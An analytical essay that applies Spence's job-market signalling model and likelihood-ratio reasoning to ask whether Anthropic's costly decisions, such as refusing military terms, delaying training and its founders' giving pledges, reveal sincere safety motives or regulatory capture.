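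## What Anthropic's costly choices show about its motives

Anthropic answered Altman in October 2026 by saying that its proposals cover only frontier models. A company would have said that whether it was sincere or seeking an advantage. Actions are usually better evidence of motive than statements, but even a very expensive action can reveal nothing about motive.

### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of an employer who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones a half.

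If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, the less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get it. The more productive applicants do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same raise. The employer can then use education to identify the more productive applicants, even if they learned nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

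A costly act is evidence of sincerity only if it costs a sincere company less than it would cost one that merely wants an advantage. The difference needn't be in money, since Spence counts psychic costs too. Two companies that refuse the same contract lose the same revenue, but the one that thinks the work is wrong also avoids doing something it would regret.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the chance that a sincere company would do something, divided by the chance that a company seeking an advantage would do it. Multiplying the odds of sincerity by this ratio gives the new odds. The table uses invented numbers to show how an observer who starts with odds of 1 to 1 would update them after learning of each of three acts.

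| Invented act | Chance if sincere | Chance if seeking advantage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a large contract over a safety rule | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Publishes a safety plan that customers want | 90% | 90% | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Weakens an old safety promise | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

The safety plan leaves the odds unchanged because both kinds of company would publish it, however much it cost to write. The observer ends up 60% confident that the company is sincere. Multiplying like this assumes that the acts are independent evidence, which they aren't if the company did several of them to build a good reputation.

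### Four choices from 2025 and 2026

| Choice | Cost | Who bore it | Self-interested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing two military uses of Claude | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and the risk of losing far more | Anthropic's shareholders, and military users who lost Claude | It pleases staff and customers who dislike surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Turning away Chinese-controlled customers | "Hundreds of millions" of dollars, by Anthropic's own estimate | Anthropic and those customers | It makes Claude harder to copy |
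| Quarrelling with the Trump administration | Worse access to officials and government contracts | Anthropic | It wins favour with states, Democrats or customers |
| Delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks | A later release | Anthropic, and customers waiting for a better model | It frees computing for paying customers and supports the case for a law that slows everyone |

Of these choices, Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms is the best evidence of sincerity. The agreement was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Hegseth had also threatened to bar the company from working with the military's partners, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic depends on all three for computing. A company interested only in its market position could have accepted "all lawful uses" and repeated the Pentagon's point that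 mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Anthropic's leaders may have expected a court to protect the company, but they couldn't have been sure that it would.

OpenAI and Google had the same reason as Anthropic to fear copying by Chinese-controlled customers, but according to Anthropic, neither had restricted those customers as strictly. That suggests the commercial reason alone wasn't enough to motivate Anthropic's restrictions.

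The training delay is harder to interpret. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a kind of costly signal that involves "reducible costs", which a company incurs at the start but can recover later. The delay seems to fit this description. Anthropic continued small-scale research and development while the main training waited, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, so it may make up some of the lost time.

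### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it decided not to release the first Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, says the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it wasn't clear-cut. In 2026 Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

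Amodei compared the decision whether to release Claude in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. If the AI industry was like that in 2022, a company seeking an advantage would have released Claude immediately, so holding it back would be strong evidence of sincerity.

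But Anthropic may have expected the decision to cost much less than the billions it did, because nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular ChatGPT would be. It also had ordinary reasons to wait. A bad launch can ruin a small company, and serving millions of users takes a lot of computing power. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of which reason mattered most.

Regulatory capture is an unlikely motive for the delay, because at the time there was no SB 1047 to influence and no Senate hearing to prepare for. Perrigo writes that many people in AI safety later took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, and the company kept much of that reputation as it grew. But nobody knew beforehand how valuable that reputation would be, so it would have been strange for Anthropic to give up the lead in a new market to gain it.

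### The founders' pledges

In January 2026, Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei wrote at the time that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder then had about $3.7 billion, which would put the pledges at about $21 billion in total. At the IPO's offer price in November, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

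The part the founders plan to keep has grown in value too, from about $0.7 billion each in January to about $4 billion each at the offer price. They also won't lose control by giving away shares, because their voting majority comes from a separate special share.

Billionaires' past pledges give reason for doubt. Members of the Giving Pledge, which began in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth. The combined wealth of its original American members has risen 283% since then, and much of their giving has gone to private foundations, according to a report cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

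If the founders do give the money away, that will be good evidence against personal greed. It will be weaker evidence that they don't want Anthropic to beat its competitors, because a founder who plans to give away 80% of his shares still wants them to be worth as much as possible. He might even be more willing to bend the rules in the company's favour if he thinks the profits will save lives.

Anthropic's plan to commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which Amodei has listed among the company's sacrifices, is weaker evidence still. The fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a foundation, it has no minimum yearly payout and files no public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has said the fund will report on its activities and won't pay for lobbying or political giving. But until the fund pays money out, Anthropic will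 only have moved shares into a company it controls. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't "get too excited" before seeing evidence, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

### Would a captor make an enemy of the White House?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that its quarrels with the administration are evidence against Sacks's charge. A company pursuing the "sophisticated" regulatory capture strategy he described would want the goodwill of the officials who write and enforce federal rules, so Anthropic was either pursuing that strategy very badly or not pursuing it.

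The argument is weaker for quarrels that Anthropic did not choose. Amodei insulted Trump before the 2024 election, when he could not know who would win. After Sacks's post, Anthropic tried to make peace. Amodei's statement that October mentioned that the company had joined a White House pledge on AI in health care and sent an executive to an event of the White House's AI education task force. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one Anthropic founder would give money to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. Anthropic wanted good relations but would not do everything the government asked to get them. The Pentagon's terms are the clearest case, because Hegseth told the company in advance what would happen if it refused.

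Pleasing state governments would be a weak reason for Anthropic to make an enemy of the White House. Newsom had wanted an AI law since 2024 and didn't need Anthropic to fight Trump over it. States also can't restrict chip exports or grant exemptions from federal antitrust law, and a hostile White House was trying to override the state AI laws that did exist.

A later administration is a more plausible audience, especially since the Democrats won Congress. But the next president doesn't take office until January 2029, and Anthropic had forecast that extremely capable AI could arrive by 2027. If the company believed this, it would have been foolish to give up on the government in power during the years it thought most important. This explanation therefore fits best with the view that Anthropic was exaggerating, because a company that didn't believe its own forecasts could wait.

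Appealing to customers may be the best alternative explanation, because so little of Anthropic's revenue comes from government. Foreign companies in particular might trust a supplier that had refused the American military. But many large American customers also sell to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's order would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The fact that Anthropic made enemies is good evidence against a careful plan to capture federal regulators, but much weaker evidence about what it wanted in California.

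### Reputation and recruits

Spence limited his model to people who enter a market too seldom to build a reputation. Anthropic, by contrast, deals with the same legislators, customers and researchers year after year, so it can treat a sacrifice as an investment in its reputation. A company seeking an advantage might do the same. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential bet" was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

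The need to recruit and keep researchers makes Anthropic's motives even harder to separate. Suppose its leaders cared only about profit but most of its researchers were sincere. If the company accepted autonomous weapons, so many researchers might resign that it would lose more than the Pentagon's business was worth, so even these leaders would refuse. The refusal would still be evidence that somebody at Anthropic cared about more than profit, but not necessarily the people who decide what to ask of Congress.

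Companies can also use voluntary precautions to influence the law. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* uses a game-theoretic model and finds that a company's self-regulation can prevent legislation, but can also lead regulators to demand more from that company if legislation passes anyway. A company that already takes the precautions might want the legislation, since only its competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic's first RSP fits this explanation fairly well, since SB 53 later required something similar.

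*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes, among other problems, that signals can lose their meaning over time. Publishing a safety policy distinguished Anthropic in September 2023, but no longer did so after OpenAI and Google had published theirs and California had made publication compulsory.

### Chosen examples and shrinking costs

Anthropic chose which examples to cite in its own defence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company faces 20 conflicts between safety and profit. A sincere company chooses safety in 15 of them, while a company seeking an advantage chooses it in only 5, when doing so loses little profit. Both can publish a list of five sacrifices, so a reader who sees only the list learns almost nothing about which kind of company published it. Critics' lists of broken promises have the same problem, because critics also choose what to include.

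A fixed sum also matters less to a company as it grows. Losing $900 million a year to the ban on Chinese-controlled customers would have been about 13% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2025 but only 1.3% a year later, though the lost sales would probably have grown too. A company worth more than $1 trillion can give up even a billion dollars to look principled without losing much. Delays are better evidence at that size, because six weeks is the same share of any company's year.

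Anthropic's sacrifices should therefore be judged by what they seemed likely to cost when it made them. By that standard, the Pentagon refusal keeps much of its value as evidence of the company's motives, even though revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

### The evidence on the other side

Anthropic has also made choices that a company seeking an advantage would be more likely to make. It accepted Gulf money despite Amodei's worry about enriching dictators, and it replaced its promise to pause with one that depends on its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that by rewriting the promise, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

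CSET calls a public promise "tying hands" if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Anthropic's promise to pause was such a signal, but breaking it did the company little harm. Three months after rewriting the promise, Anthropic raised $65 billion at more than twice its previous valuation. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay from June 2026, notes that a binding commitment "alive at $183 billion was gone by $380 billion" in valuation. The essay concedes that a timeline can't show what people intended.

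These choices are evidence against the view that safety comes first at Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence for Sacks's version of the charge. A company trying to frighten legislators into strict rules needs to look stricter than its competitors, and weakening its own policy makes that harder. Competitive pressure explains the policy rewrite and the Gulf money better than a plan to capture regulators does.

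### What would separate the motives better

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly" (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). She wondered whether competition from Chinese open-source models would make companies rethink their safeguards. A clear example of such a test would be if Anthropic delayed a release for a long time while a competitor was selling a better model. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the delay was real if Anthropic gave them the original release schedule beforehand.

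Evaluators could also avoid cherry-picked examples by recording every major decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those Anthropic would rather not discuss. The proportion decided each way would be far more informative than a list of examples chosen by either side.

The particular rules Anthropic supports would also be evidence of its motives. If it had the leading model when Congress voted on a 60- to 90-day waiting period, supporting the rule would mean giving up much of its lead. If it asked for a restriction on open-weight models that did nothing to reduce danger, that would be the AI equivalent of Stigler's truck limits and strong evidence for Sacks's charge.

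The founders could make their pledges more credible by transferring shares to independent charities as soon as they are free to, while the price is high and before anyone can force them. Internal documents would be the most useful evidence on regulatory capture, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation or a lawsuit might reveal some. A memo estimating how much a bill would cost competitors would support Sacks's charge more than anything Anthropic has said in public. Anthropic's defense would gain just as much from evidence that its leaders had privately turned down a profitable rule because it wouldn't make anyone safer.
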